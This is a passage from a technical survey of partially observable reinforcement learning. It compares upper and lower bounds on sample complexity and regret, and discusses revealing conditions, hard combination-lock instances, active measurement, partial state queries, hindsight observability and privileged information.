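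The learner now tests the combination of label and result for uniformity, and this combination has on the order of SO possible values. The test therefore takes √(SO)/(σε)² episodes instead of √O/(σε)². With ten locks and 100 results there are 1,000 combinations, so coincidences are ten times as rare. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of draws, so the learner needs √10, or about 3.2, times as many draws to compensate. Multiplying by the number of entrances raises the dependence on S to S^1.5.

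This version gives the larger bound when S exceeds A². Quadrupling the number of states then multiplies the lower bound by eight, compared with four when the state is visible.

The condition O ≥ S seems out of place here, since the m-step condition is meant for problems with more states than observations. Chen and colleagues explain that S ≤ O^m is enough. The environment can identify each position in the tree by a sequence of observations over m successive steps, instead of giving each position its own observation.

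### Where the bounds meet

The table gives numbers of episodes, omitting constants and logarithmic factors, and assumes that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. The two rows for revealing problems also assume O ≥ SA and omit the exponential caps.

| Problems | Upper bound | Lower bound | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible state | SAH ÷ ε² | SAH ÷ ε² | 1 |
| Single-step revealing | S²OAH³ ÷ (α²ε²) | S√O AH ÷ (α²ε²) | S√O × H² |
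| m-step revealing, m ≥ 2 | S²OA^m H³ ÷ (α²ε²) | max(S^1.5, SA) × √O A^(m−1) H ÷ (α²ε²) | The smaller of S√O and A√(SO), × H² |
| All POMDPs | A^H ÷ ε² × a polynomial in S, A, O and H | A^(H−1) ÷ ε² | A polynomial in S, A, O and H |

For small α, the dependence on α and ε is settled. The number of episodes must grow with the product of 1/α² and 1/ε², whereas the earlier lower bound had only 1/α in place of 1/α². Jin and colleagues' algorithm for deterministic transitions needs fewer episodes, because the number depends on the larger of the two factors instead of their product. With α = ε = 0.01, the larger factor is 10,000 and the product is 100 million. The lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the product when transitions are random. In the hard instance, the product arises because the secret entrance works only with probability ε. If it worked every time, recognising it would take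 about √O/α² draws, whatever the value of ε.

The factor A^m is also unavoidable in m-step problems, because the version with several possible revealing actions matches it. The exponents of S, O and H remain uncertain. In the single-step case, the true exponent is between 1 and 2 for S, between 1/2 and 1 for O, and between 1 and 3 for H.

With 10 states, 100 observations and five actions, S²OA is 50,000 and SA√O is 500, so the single-step bounds differ by a factor of 100. The full upper bound also has a factor of 1 + SA/O, which is 1.5 here and raises the ratio to 150. For episodes of 20 steps, H² multiplies the ratio by 400, to 60,000.

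The uncertainty about O matters most where there are many possible observations. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) gives medicine and dialogue systems as examples. A patient's condition can produce many observations, and a conversation has far more possible words than topics. With S = 10 states and O = 10,000 observations, the factor S√O is 1,000.

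### Why a general measure of difficulty misses the factor √O

Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) in 2021 as a general measure of how hard a class of problems is to learn. It is the value of the trade-off between lost reward and γ times the information gained, which the E2D algorithm solves in each round. A small DEC means the learner can always find policies that either perform well or show that its current estimate is wrong. The DEC also leads to lower bounds, possibly with less work than constructing a hard instance by hand.

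For m-step revealing POMDPs, the version of the DEC for finding a good policy is at most of order SA^mH²/(α²γ). Chen and colleagues infer that no lower bound derived from this DEC can exceed SA^mH²/(α²ε²), which does not depend on O. Ignoring factors of H, their own lower bound is larger by a factor of at least √O.

The DEC does not capture the factor √O because it compares the current estimate with one candidate model at a time. Each candidate model specifies which results of the revealing action are more likely, and distinguishing one such model from the uniform case takes only about 1/(σε)² draws. The factor √O arises because the learner has to allow for about 2^(O/2) possible patterns of more likely results.

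Upper bounds based on the DEC include a separate term with log N, where N is the number of models. Foster and colleagues asked whether the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, which is often much smaller, could replace log N. The hard instance shows that it can't in general. The best policy there is always a fixed sequence of actions, so the logarithm of the number of candidates is at most H log A. With 10,000 observations, five actions and 20 steps, that is about 32, while the patterns alone contribute about 3,500 to log N. If log N could be replaced this way, the number of trials needed would not grow with O, which would contradict the lower bound. For the same reason, log N can't be replaced by the logarithm of the number of possible value functions, which give the best achievable reward after each history.

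### What it would take to close the gap

A more careful analysis of the same family can't close the gap. Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm built specifically for the version with parallel locks. For each entrance, it tries every possible run of secret actions up to the first chance to take the revealing action. It spends about √(SO)/(σ²ε²) episodes on each combination and applies a uniformity test to the results. After it has found the entrance, it works out the rest of the secret sequence in blocks of m actions, using the same test. In total it needs about

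S^1.5 √O A^m H ÷ (α²ε²) episodes.

This is within a factor of A of the lower bound, and Chen and colleagues believe a better analysis could remove that factor. But the general upper bound is larger than the number of trials this algorithm needs by a factor of √(SO), even ignoring H. Since the algorithm solves every problem in the family, no proof based on the family can show that the factor of √(SO) is unavoidable.

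The special algorithm needs fewer episodes than OMLE because it only has to detect that a distribution is uneven. OMLE's guarantee contains the factor O because it must hold for every possible emission table. A stronger lower bound would probably need problems where the learner must discover which observations are more likely in each state. Contextual bandits are somewhat similar, since the learner has to study each observation separately. Their bound of OA/ε² is proportional to O but does not contain S or 1/α². Chen and colleagues suggest building hard instances from other problems in distribution testing. An algorithm that needs fewer episodes could also close the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

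They called the gap an open question in 2023. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no paper that narrows it, although one may exist. Results on related problems do not narrow it either. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* assumes that the learner knows the emission matrix. In the hard instance, such a learner would know in advance which observations are more likely, and the factor √O would disappear.

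*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* proves a lower bound using a game in which the learner must find the best of d routes. With T episodes, the best route's advantage per episode is set to order √(d/T), which forces policy regret of at least order √(dT), even if observations fully reveal the state and the opponent has no memory. This matches the paper's upper bound in T and in the eluder dimension, which is of order d here, but not in the horizon or the length of the opponent's memory. Because the state is visible in this game, the bound does not show how much regret is added by having to infer a hidden state.

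## When gathering information costs reward

A routine blood test gives a result regardless of what the clinician decides, but a biopsy gives one only if the clinician orders it, and the procedure can harm the patient. This difference affects how fast a learner's regret grows.

The clinic described earlier tests each patient's blood once and cannot tell whether a positive result means a 47% or a 76% chance of disease. Treating an ill patient gains 2 units and treating a healthy one loses 3, so treatment is worthwhile above a 60% chance of disease, and the clinic needs to know which figure is right. Suppose that the effects of treatment take years to appear, and that a biopsy shows for certain whether the patient is ill but does 1.5 units of harm. At a 47% chance of disease, the biopsy result is worth 0.94 units, because the clinician can then treat only if the patient is ill. At 76% it is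 worth 0.71 units, and it is never worth more than 1.2, whatever the chance of disease. A clinician who knew all the probabilities would therefore never order a biopsy. The clinic can find out which figure is right with about 30 biopsies of patients who test positive, but each biopsy loses 0.56 or 0.79 units compared with the best policy, depending on whether the chance of disease is 47% or 76%.

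If a biopsy did only 0.5 units of harm, the best policy would order one after every positive result, so the clinic would learn from biopsies without any regret. Gathering information adds to regret only when an agent that knew the model would not have given up reward to get it.

### Informative actions and rewarding actions

Under the single-step revealing condition, every observation carries information about the state, even while the agent follows the best policy it knows. For m ≥ 2, one informative action sequence can be enough to satisfy the condition, even if the others reveal nothing. Chen and colleagues point out that the sequences that reveal the state can therefore be completely different from those that earn a high reward.

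In the hard instance with the tree and the lock, gathering information means giving up reward, because the revealing action ends any chance of reward in that episode and the best policy never takes it. Each use of the revealing action loses at least the reward of 1/4 that staying at the root would have earned, and the maximum reward per episode is 1.

### The lower bound and its three terms

For m ≥ 2, Chen and colleagues prove that any algorithm has an expected regret, on some problem in the family, of at least

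(c ÷ m) × min{(S√O A^m H ÷ α²)^(1/3) × K^(2/3), √(SA^(H/2)HK), K},

where c is a fixed constant. The theorem requires O ≥ S ≥ 8, A ≥ 3, H ≥ 8 log₂ S + 2m and α ≤ 0.1.

A rough calculation shows where the terms come from. Write X for S√O A^m H/α² and Y for SA^(H/2)H. The learner has three options:

- It can look for the secret entrance with the revealing action. This takes about X/ε² tests, each of which loses a constant amount, so the cost is about X/ε².
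- It can guess action sequences and watch the rewards. This takes about Y/ε² episodes, but a wrong guess earns only about ε less than staying at the root, so the cost is about Y/ε.
- It can stay at the root. If there is a secret entrance, this loses about ε per episode, or εK in total.

We can choose ε to make the learner's smallest loss as large as possible. Testing loses as much reward as staying when ε = (X/K)^(1/3), and each then loses X^(1/3)K^(2/3). Guessing loses as much as staying when ε = √(Y/K), and each then loses √(YK). The last term, K, is the most reward that any learner can lose in K episodes.

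With 10 states, 100 observations, five actions, 32 steps, m = 2 and α = 0.1, X is 8 million. Ignoring constants, the K^(2/3) term is the smallest of the three between 8 million and about 2 × 10²⁷ episodes. The bound grows in proportion to K below that range and as √K above it, where guessing loses less reward than testing. No real learner will play enough episodes to reach the √K range.

### Exploring first and then committing

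The simple strategy described earlier for OOM-UCB, which explores for N episodes and then keeps to the best policy found, achieves the K^(2/3) rate here too. Leaving out all other factors, its regret is

N + K ÷ √N.

For a million episodes this gives:

| Exploratory episodes N | Cost of exploring | Loss afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 6,300 | 6,300 | 12,600 | 18,900 |
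| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives N = (K/2)^(2/3), which is 6,300 here, and a total loss of about 1.9 × K^(2/3). The gap between this and the √K rate widens as K grows. Cutting the average loss per episode to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many episodes at the K^(2/3) rate, compared with 100 times as many at the √K rate.

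The strategy requires K to be known in advance. If K is unknown, the learner can restart the strategy in successive blocks, each twice as long as the one before. Its regret still grows as K^(2/3), but with a larger constant.

With the best known sample complexity for m-step problems, 1/√N becomes √(C/N), where C is S²OA^m H³/α² if O is at least SA. The best N and the regret are then both of order C^(1/3)K^(2/3). This regret matches the lower bound in K, A and α, but is larger by a factor of (S√O H²)^(1/3). With 10 states and 100 observations, S and O contribute a factor of about 4.6 to this gap, while the corresponding factor for sample complexity can be as large as 100.

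### When the agent can learn and earn at once

In the single-step version of the hard instance, the lock itself produces informative observations, so the learner can test an entrance while losing only about ε per episode. This reduces the total reward lost to testing from about X/ε² to X/ε, where the formula for X uses m = 1. That loss equals εK when ε = √(X/K), which gives a regret of √(XK).

Chen and colleagues prove this rate more directly. Low regret implies a good final policy, so an algorithm with much less regret would contradict their lower bound on sample complexity. Under the conditions of that bound, which include α ≤ 1/(5H), regret is at least a constant times

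min{√(S√O AHK) ÷ α, √(SA^(H/2)HK), K}.

They also show that OMLE, MOPS and a variant of E2D have regret of at most √(S²O²AH³K) ÷ α when O ≥ SA, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier upper bounds contained 1/α², but this one matches the lower bound in its dependence on both α and K. It is still larger than the lower bound by a factor of √S × O^(3/4) × H. With 10 states and 100 observations, √S × O^(3/4) is 100, so much less is known about how regret depends on the number of observations.

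*Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* extends the √K rate to some tasks that never reset, provided the learner already knows the emission probabilities.

However, free information does not always lead to √K regret. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2023) studies problems where a hidden type stays fixed during an episode and the agent receives one free hint about it at the start. In the paper's hard instance, the hint is useless in at least a quarter of episodes, and the agent then needs a secret sequence of actions to do well. Learning that sequence from those episodes takes exponentially many guesses. In the other episodes, the hint points strongly to one type, for which a particular action earns a large reward immediately. The agent could learn the sequence from these episodes, but only by giving up that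 reward.

The resulting lower bound is of order (A/α²)^(1/3)K^(2/3), ignoring other quantities, until K is exponentially large in the number of types. Kwon and colleagues match the growth in K by exploring first and then committing. Regret grows faster than √K because the agent could earn more reward by acting differently in the episodes where it gathers information, even though no action in their problem is a test with an explicit penalty.

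### A stronger revealing condition

In 2023, Chen and colleagues suggested that √K regret might be possible for m ≥ 2 if every sequence of m − 1 actions had to reveal something about the state, but they left the question open. This condition would exclude the hard instance, where the good and bad states look the same under every action except the revealing one.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (June 2026) comes close to an answer. It assumes that any difference between two candidate models of the environment's next step shows up in the following few observations, whatever policy the learner uses. Under this assumption, policy regret grows as √K up to logarithmic factors. If the opponent has only one possible action, the game is a POMDP and policy regret is ordinary regret, so the bound covers some multi-step POMDPs. The proof has further requirements,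 chiefly that the probabilities of possible histories stay above some minimum under every candidate model. The result therefore supports the suggestion but doesn't establish it for all problems that meet the stronger condition.

The algorithm in that paper keeps one policy for a long stretch of episodes but drops it as soon as the data contradict the model behind it. This check is necessary because, on one problem that meets all the assumptions, the same approach with a fixed schedule has expected regret of at least K/4.

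Regret of order √K is also possible without a stronger revealing condition. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025), each action has its own probability of producing an observation. The regret bound is of order √(d³K ÷ (1 − γ)³), where γ is the discount factor and d is the dimension of a feature map that the learner receives in advance. If the map is accurate enough, this matches the known rate for comparable problems with a visible state. The bound holds for any observation probabilities because regret is measured against the best policy under the same limits on observation, which must also give up reward if good decisions require observations that reduce it.

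### Choosing when to measure

*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies an agent that first decides whether to measure the latent state and then chooses an ordinary action. The agent always sees part of the state and, even without measuring, gets a noisy observation of the latent part. Measuring reveals the latent part exactly. It doesn't reduce the immediate reward, but it can make the next state worse.

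The application is HeartSteps, a digital programme that encourages physical activity. Each day, the agent decides whether to send a survey about the user's commitment to being active and whether to send a walking suggestion. Sending too many of either reduces the user's engagement and makes later suggestions less effective.

The study splits the value of a measurement into two parts. The immediate part is the gain from choosing the next action with the state known, such as the 0.94 units in the biopsy example, and is never negative. The delayed part is the measurement's effect on later states. Even an agent that knows the model perfectly may keep measuring, because random transitions make the state uncertain again. An agent measuring a hidden reward, however, can stop once it has estimated the average reward well.

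The option to measure makes the problem two-step revealing when the state at each step is defined to include the result of the last measurement. If the agent measures now, its next observation contains the current latent state, so no two states can produce the same observations. One such action is enough, even if the agent learns nothing when it does not measure. The study gives 1 as a lower bound on the smallest singular value. Other random observations that accompany the measurement can lower this value, as they do in block MDPs, but α as Chen and colleagues define it is still at least 1. The queries in *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (2023), which return exact components of the state, work in a similar way.

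With finitely many states and a fixed horizon, polynomially many episodes are then enough to find a good policy if the reward depends only on the visible part of the state. HeartSteps does not meet this last requirement because its reward is the user's commitment, which only a survey reveals. The two-step condition alone guarantees no better than the K^(2/3) rate for regret.

The study's algorithm is a practical method without a regret bound. It represents the belief by 50 weighted particles, each a possible history of the latent state with its own estimate of the model. Particles that predict the observations well gain weight, and after a measurement every particle takes the measured value. The algorithm then estimates the long-run value of each decision by Bayesian linear regression on features of the belief, such as its mean and spread. To explore, it samples the regression coefficients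 from their posterior distribution and takes the action that looks best under that sample.

The experiments used 42 simulated users, each built from one HeartSteps participant's data, and repeated every comparison 50 times. They varied how strongly a user's commitment changes the effect of a suggestion, and how much a survey harms the next day's commitment. The table shows both as average effect sizes relative to random variation in commitment, along with the method that had the highest total reward.

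| Influence of commitment on a suggestion's effect | Survey harm 0 | Survey harm 0.010 | Survey harm 0.039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | Always measure | Never measure | Never measure |
| 0.119 | Always measure | Choose when to measure | Never measure |
| 0.191 | Always measure | Choose when to measure | Never measure |

(The paper's discussion swaps the names of the two levels of harm. The table follows its description of the plots.)

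When surveys did no harm, the active method earned slightly less reward than constant measurement. At the higher level of harm, it earned less at first than the method that never measures, but later gained reward faster. It also estimated how commitment changes from day to day almost as accurately as constant measurement, so fairly few surveys were enough to learn the model. Without any surveys, the errors were much larger. A fourth method, Dyna-ATMQ, generally earned less than the others. It had to divide the continuous variables into 64 discrete states, which hid small changes in reward.

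These comparisons favour the active method in one respect, because the simulator uses linear equations of the same form as the algorithm's own model. The researchers also assumed that surveys do harm and set the size of that effect by hand, because the original HeartSteps data contained no such effect.

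## Observing part of the true state

The HeartSteps agent can measure all of its hidden state, but many agents can measure only part of theirs at a time. For example, a radio that shares its frequencies with other users can check only a few channels before it transmits, because sensing takes time and energy. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *Theoretical Hardness and Tractability of POMDPs in RL*, ask how much of the state an agent has to see to learn in polynomially many episodes. The results below come from their January 2026 revision, titled *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information*.

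### Querying some of the components

In Shi and colleagues' model, the latent state is a list of d components, each of which takes one of |S̃| values, so there are S = |S̃|^d states. At each step, the agent queries up to d̃ < d components and sees their exact values, which the paper calls partial online state information (POSI). The agent then picks one of the queried components and an action. The reward depends only on that component's value and the action.

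For example, a radio with five channels, each either free or busy, has d = 5 and |S̃| = 2, so there are 32 states. If d̃ = 2, the radio senses two channels, transmits on one of them, and earns a reward if that channel is free.

The radio may sense different channels at different steps, so one might expect the agent to recover the whole state by combining several queries. If the radio had to sense the same channels at every step, some component could stay hidden throughout, and the problem would be an ordinary POMDP with that component as its latent state.

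### Why two bits out of three can be worthless

In the worst case, piecing the state together is impossible. Shi and colleagues prove that for every d̃ < d there are problems where any algorithm needs on the order of

A^(H−1) ÷ ε² episodes,

which is as many as in a combination lock with no informative observations at all.

A lock with a three-bit state shows why. The lock is in its good mode if the number of ones is even (000, 011, 101 or 110) and in its bad mode if it is odd (001, 010, 100 or 111). At every step, the environment sets the first two bits with new coin flips, then sets the third so that the number of ones matches the current mode. As before, one secret action per step keeps the lock in the good mode, and any other action switches it to the bad mode for the rest of the episode.

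An agent that queries any two of the bits sees two independent fair coin flips, whatever the mode. Spreading the queries over time doesn't help, because the bits are flipped again at each step. If they stayed the same, the agent could learn the mode by querying two bits at one step and the third at the next.

In the earlier example with four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the figure therefore stays at about 26 million episodes when the learner sees two bits per step. It would fall to at most 27 failed episodes if the learner saw all three.

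The rest of the proof compares action sequences to slot machines, as for the original lock, but one detail of the appendix's construction needs correcting. All components are 1 at the last step in the good mode and 0 in the bad mode. A query at that step therefore reveals the mode without noise, and the learner needs only about A^(H−1) episodes, without the factor 1/ε². Making the last state random restores this factor, and the theorem then holds. If all components are 1 with probability 1/2 + ε in the good mode and 1/2 in the bad mode, and the agent earns a reward for a 1, each episode again provides only one slightly biased coin flip.

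In the 2023 version of the model, the agent saw the answers only after acting. The lower bound also holds in that case, because the answers contain no information about the mode whether the agent sees them before or after acting.

### A noisy signal about the other components

Learning becomes feasible if the agent also receives a noisy signal about the components it didn't query. Shi and colleagues require this signal to satisfy a revealing condition. For every query set, the signal's emission matrix has a column for each combination of unqueried values, and the matrix's smallest singular value must be at least α. In the three-bit lock, a reading of the third bit that is right 60% of the time gives α = 0.2. The agent can then guess the mode correctly 60% of the time at each step, so it can find the secret actions one by one.

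The signal only has to separate the |S̃|^(d−d̃) combinations of unqueried values instead of all |S̃|^d states. If the radio senses four of its five channels, a signal with two possible values can be enough. Without queries, the single-step revealing condition would require at least 32 possible observations.

For this case, Shi and colleagues adapt OMLE, which plays the best policy of the most favourable model that still fits the data. Histories now include the queries and their answers, and the optimistic step chooses a rule for querying together with a rule for acting. The observable operators depend on two consecutive query sets, because each operator turns predictions about one signal into predictions about the next, and the query sets determine which components those signals describe. The regret bound is

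|S̃|^(2(d−d̃)) × (OA ÷ α²) × √(K(|S̃|^(2d)A + |S̃|^(d−d̃)O)),

times a polynomial in H and logarithmic factors. For five components with two values each, the first factor shrinks as follows:

| Components queried per step (d̃) | Combinations of unqueried values | Factor \|S̃\|^(2(d−d̃)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 256 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

The term |S̃|^(2d)A under the square root stays at 1,024 × A in this example for every d̃, because the learner still has to learn how all 32 states change.

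The appendix gives the factor |S̃|^(2(d−d̃)) without deriving it. The appendix bounds a model's errors on policies the learner has already played, then applies the same bound to the policy the learner is about to play. The standard analysis of OMLE needs the eluder argument for this step.

The √K rate also follows from the standard OMLE guarantee. If each action also specifies the next query set, and the state includes the current one, then the exact answers and the noisy signal together satisfy the ordinary single-step revealing condition with the same α. The resulting bound is polynomial in the number of states and the number of possible query sets.

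Extra queries probably help. The appendix proves that inferring the unqueried components from the signal magnifies errors by a factor of at most √(|S̃|^(d−d̃)) ÷ α, compared with √S ÷ α when the agent must infer the whole state. For five binary components, the numerator falls from 5.7 without queries to 1.4 with four. But the exact rate at which the regret bound falls as d̃ increases is unproven.

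### Checking the lower bounds

Shi and colleagues also state two lower bounds on regret for this case, both with a noiseless signal (α = 1):

H × |S̃|^((d−d̃)/2) × √(AK) and H × |S̃|^(d/2) × √(AK),

up to constants and logarithms. They use the bound with d − d̃ to argue that a larger query budget makes the problem inherently easier. This doesn't follow, because a falling lower bound is compatible with a difficulty that stays the same. The bound with d is also larger for every d̃ and does not depend on d̃, so if it is correct, the other one adds nothing.

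Both proofs build a problem with a visible state into the query model, where the reward may depend on only one queried component and the action. In the main text's proof outline for the bound with d − d̃, a single component stores the visible state's label. There are |S̃|^(d−d̃) labels, but a component can take only |S̃| values. With five binary components and one query, 16 labels would have to fit into one bit.

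The full proof in the appendix avoids this mistake. It uses d̃ components as identical indicators, which are 1 if the state is a goal and 0 otherwise, and the remaining components encode the label. The agent earns a reward for picking any component with value 1. Labels contain ones too, so an agent outside the goal can earn a reward by picking a label component that is 1. This contradicts the appendix's claim that if the agent picks a label component, "its reward can only be worse", so the proof fails as written.

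The appendix's proof of the bound involving d stores all |S̃|^d labels in one component, which is too small to hold them. In the radio example, this means storing 32 labels in one bit.

A simpler construction saves the main conclusion. The environment draws one of the |S̃|^d states at random, and the query and the noiseless signal together reveal it completely. In each state, one unknown action slightly raises the chance that every component will be 1 at the next and last step, and the agent earns a reward only at that step. The agent has to learn the best action separately for each state, as in a contextual bandit. Its regret is therefore at least of order

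√(A × |S̃|^d × K),

whatever the value of d̃. This bound lacks the factor H, but it confirms that regret can grow exponentially with the number of components, even when nothing is hidden.

The upper and lower bounds therefore grow with K at the same rate, but they differ widely in their dependence on other quantities. With five binary components, |S̃| contributes a factor of 8,192 to the upper bound for d̃ = 1 and 128 for d̃ = 4, compared with 5.7 in the lower bound. The lower bounds do not show how regret depends on α, because they assume a noiseless signal. Shi and colleagues say that their bounds are not known to be tight in any quantity except K.

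### Components that evolve independently

The agent can also learn without a noisy signal if the components evolve independently, meaning that, given the action, each component's next value depends only on its own present value. This condition excludes the three-bit lock, where the third bit depends on the other two. Shi and colleagues also require the agent to keep the same query set throughout an episode, and they penalize it by q each time it changes the set between episodes.

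Even when the components are independent, an agent that can't make queries may need exponentially many episodes, because one component can contain a combination lock while the others stay constant.

The algorithm for this case, Pessimism Decaying Optimistic Learning (PDOL), requires d̃ ≥ 2 and has two parts that update at different rates. The slower part divides the K episodes into epochs of about √K episodes each. For each epoch, it draws one component as the leader and keeps it in the query set throughout. The other d̃ − 1 places rotate among the remaining components so that the learner gets data on all of them. The faster part updates after every episode and sets how often the learner uses each queried component for the reward. An optimistic method for problems with a visible state then chooses the action.

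Both parts give each component a weight that grows exponentially with the rewards it would have earned. The slow part first subtracts the leader's reward, because the leader would otherwise gain an advantage just from being in every query set.

With a million episodes, five channels and d̃ = 3, an epoch lasts about 1,000 episodes. The four other channels take turns in two pairs, for 500 episodes each, so the radio changes its query set about 2,000 times. In general, switching costs at most about

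q × √K × (d − 1) ÷ (d̃ − 1),

with the fraction rounded up and logarithms omitted. The stated bound on the remaining regret is

H^(5/2) × √(d|S̃|AK ÷ (d̃ − 1)) + H² × √(dK log d ÷ (d̃ − 1)),

up to logarithms and terms that grow more slowly with K. It contains d × |S̃|, which is 10 for the radio, instead of a power of |S̃|^d. Raising d̃ from 2 to 4 divides both terms by √3.

The bound depends on which policies the algorithm is compared with. PDOL draws the component it will use before taking the revealed values into account. Suppose there are three channels, each free with probability 1/2 independently at every step, and the radio can sense two. A policy that senses both and uses a free one if there is one succeeds 75% of the time, but PDOL succeeds 50% of the time. PDOL therefore loses an average of H/4 per episode relative to that policy, however long it learns.

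The √K bound therefore can't hold against the best policy that the model allows. It can hold at most against the best policy that always uses the same component, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues state explicitly for a related algorithm with d̃ = 1. PDOL scores each component on actions that it may have chosen for a different component, so a component that earns a reward only after a long run of suitable actions can look worse than it is. The proof does not deal with this problem, even for the weaker benchmark.

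Standard results for visible states give a more reliable guarantee, at least without switching costs. When components evolve independently, the queried components form a visible-state problem. If the agent starts each episode by choosing one component to follow, with that choice as its first action, this problem has about d|S̃| states. The usual online algorithm then has regret of order √(d|S̃|AH³K), up to logarithms, against the best single component.

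If the first action instead selects a set of d̃ components, the same method competes with the best policy that observes components before choosing. When three of five channels are sensed, there are ten possible sets and eight combinations of values in each, so the number of states rises from 10 to 80. In general, the number of states grows exponentially with d̃.

### The whole state, after the episode

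The three-bit lock becomes easy if the learner sees all three bits, even too late to act on them. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that act on observations alone but see the latent states they passed through after each training episode. In one of its examples, a data centre's scheduler does not know how long a job will run until the job has finished. In the lock, each failed episode would reveal the first wrong action, so 27 failures would again be enough.

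A learner that sees the hidden states in hindsight can count transitions and emissions directly. The clinic that could not tell whether a positive result meant a 47% or a 76% chance of disease could tell by finding out later whether about 30 of its positive patients had been ill.

The algorithm by Lee and colleagues, Hindsight Optimism with Bonus (HOP-B), estimates both tables from these counts. It then adds two bonuses to the reward. One is large for state-action pairs with few visits, where the transition probabilities are uncertain, and the other is large for states with few visits, where the emission probabilities are uncertain. A POMDP planner finds the best history-based policy for the estimated model with these bonuses. The bonuses depend only on latent states and actions, so the learner does not have to explore every history.

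With rewards of up to 1 per step, HOP-B finds an ε-optimal policy within

(SOH⁵ + SAH⁴) ÷ ε² episodes,

up to logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks. The bound does not contain α, so it holds even if the observations are completely uninformative. With 100 states, 100 observations, 10 actions, 20 steps and a tolerated loss of 1 out of 20, it gives about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ episodes. The best general bound for revealing problems gives 3.5 × 10¹⁴ for the same numbers, even with a perfect sensor. Part of the difference arises because Lee and colleagues assume that the probabilities stay the same from step to step.

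They also prove that any algorithm needs on the order of SO/ε² episodes on some problem. In their construction, the agent moves through a tree to one of about S small tasks. Each task puts it in one of two states at random, and the best action depends on which. Half of the observations are slightly more likely in one state and half in the other, so the learner must learn which state makes each observation more likely. HOP-B's dependence on S and O is therefore the best possible, though its dependence on H probably isn't.

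This lower bound holds even if the learner sees the state immediately during training. The final policy has to act on observations, so the learner still has to find out what each observation indicates about the state. In the worst case, a simulator that always displays the state therefore gives no better dependence on S and O than a log that reveals the states after the episode.

A second algorithm, HOP-V, handles problems with too many states or observations to list. It needs on the order of

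AH⁵r × log(number of candidate models) ÷ ε² episodes,

where r is the rank of the transition probabilities. It requires sets of candidate transition and emission models that contain the true ones, but no further condition on the observations.

Later work has varied the information the learner receives about the state. *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) replaces the revealed state with several observations of it. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) assumes that each observation, such as a camera image, identifies the state, but that the learner does not initially know how. The learner can then use the states revealed after each episode as labels to learn which state each observation identifies.

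Hindsight does not make computation easier. HOP-B has to plan in a POMDP in every round, and planning remains PSPACE-hard.

### The whole state, during training

Robot simulators show the state while an episode is still running. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists contact forces, exact velocities and terrain shape among the quantities a simulator provides but a physical robot often can't measure. Researchers call this privileged information because the policy has to work without it on the physical robot.

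Algorithms with access to the true state during training use it in two main ways. In expert distillation, a teacher policy learns to act using the full state, and a student policy learns to imitate it from observations alone. In an asymmetric actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions from observations, while a critic with access to the state estimates future rewards and guides the actor's training.

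Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, show that distillation can fail to find a good policy even when the observations are informative. In the clinic, for example, a teacher that sees who is ill doesn't need biopsies, so it never orders one and treats exactly the ill patients. After a positive blood test, 47% of patients are ill, so a student that copies the teacher's actions in the same proportions treats 47% of them at random and loses about 0.3 units per patient on average. If a biopsy does 0.5 units of harm, ordering one and treating only the ill gains 0.44 units, but the student can't learn this from a teacher that never orders biopsies.

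Distillation works under what Cai and colleagues call the deterministic filter condition. Under this condition, the previous state, the action and the new observation together determine the new state, so an agent that knows its current state can always work out the next one. Both the number of episodes and the computing time are then polynomial.

For observable POMDPs in general, they use an actor-critic method instead. A critic that evaluates only the state can give the actor misleading estimates, because the actor's expected reward also depends on the information it has. Their version therefore uses the states seen in training to learn to compute beliefs, and weights the critic's estimates by them. It needs polynomially many episodes and quasi-polynomial computing time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Earlier methods that avoid intractable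 planning but don't use privileged information need quasi-polynomially many episodes as well as quasi-polynomial time.

Their method also avoids a problem with HOP-B, which plans in an estimated model. Informative observations can make planning easier, but early estimates of the model may lack them even if the true environment has them.

Later work has examined when the assumptions fit real tasks. *To Distill or Decide?* reports experiments suggesting that perfect knowledge of the state is too strong an assumption for simulated robots that walk using camera images. It analyses problems where observations identify the state only approximately. With deterministic transitions, distillation performs about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. With random transitions, the teacher can keep reacting to changes that the student can't see, which can leave an error that more training doesn't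 remove. In the experiments, distillation became less competitive as the researchers added noise to the robots' motors. Training the teacher with extra noise sometimes produced a better student, probably because such a teacher acts similarly in similar states, so the student's mistakes about the state matter less.

*PriPG-RL* (2026) uses a planner with privileged information to guide a learner, aiming to reduce the number of trials. Its benchmark is the best policy that reacts only to the learner's current input. If that input is a single observation, that policy can perform much worse than the best history-based policy.

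In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025), the critic's privileged training signal can cover only some of the state's features. Its test problems include randomly generated ones in which the critic receives selected features exactly and the actor receives a noisy subset of them. Such signals may be useful in practice, but the hardness theorem rules out a general guarantee. In the three-bit lock, for example, two of the bits alone would give the critic no information about the mode.

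## A hidden type that stays fixed through an episode

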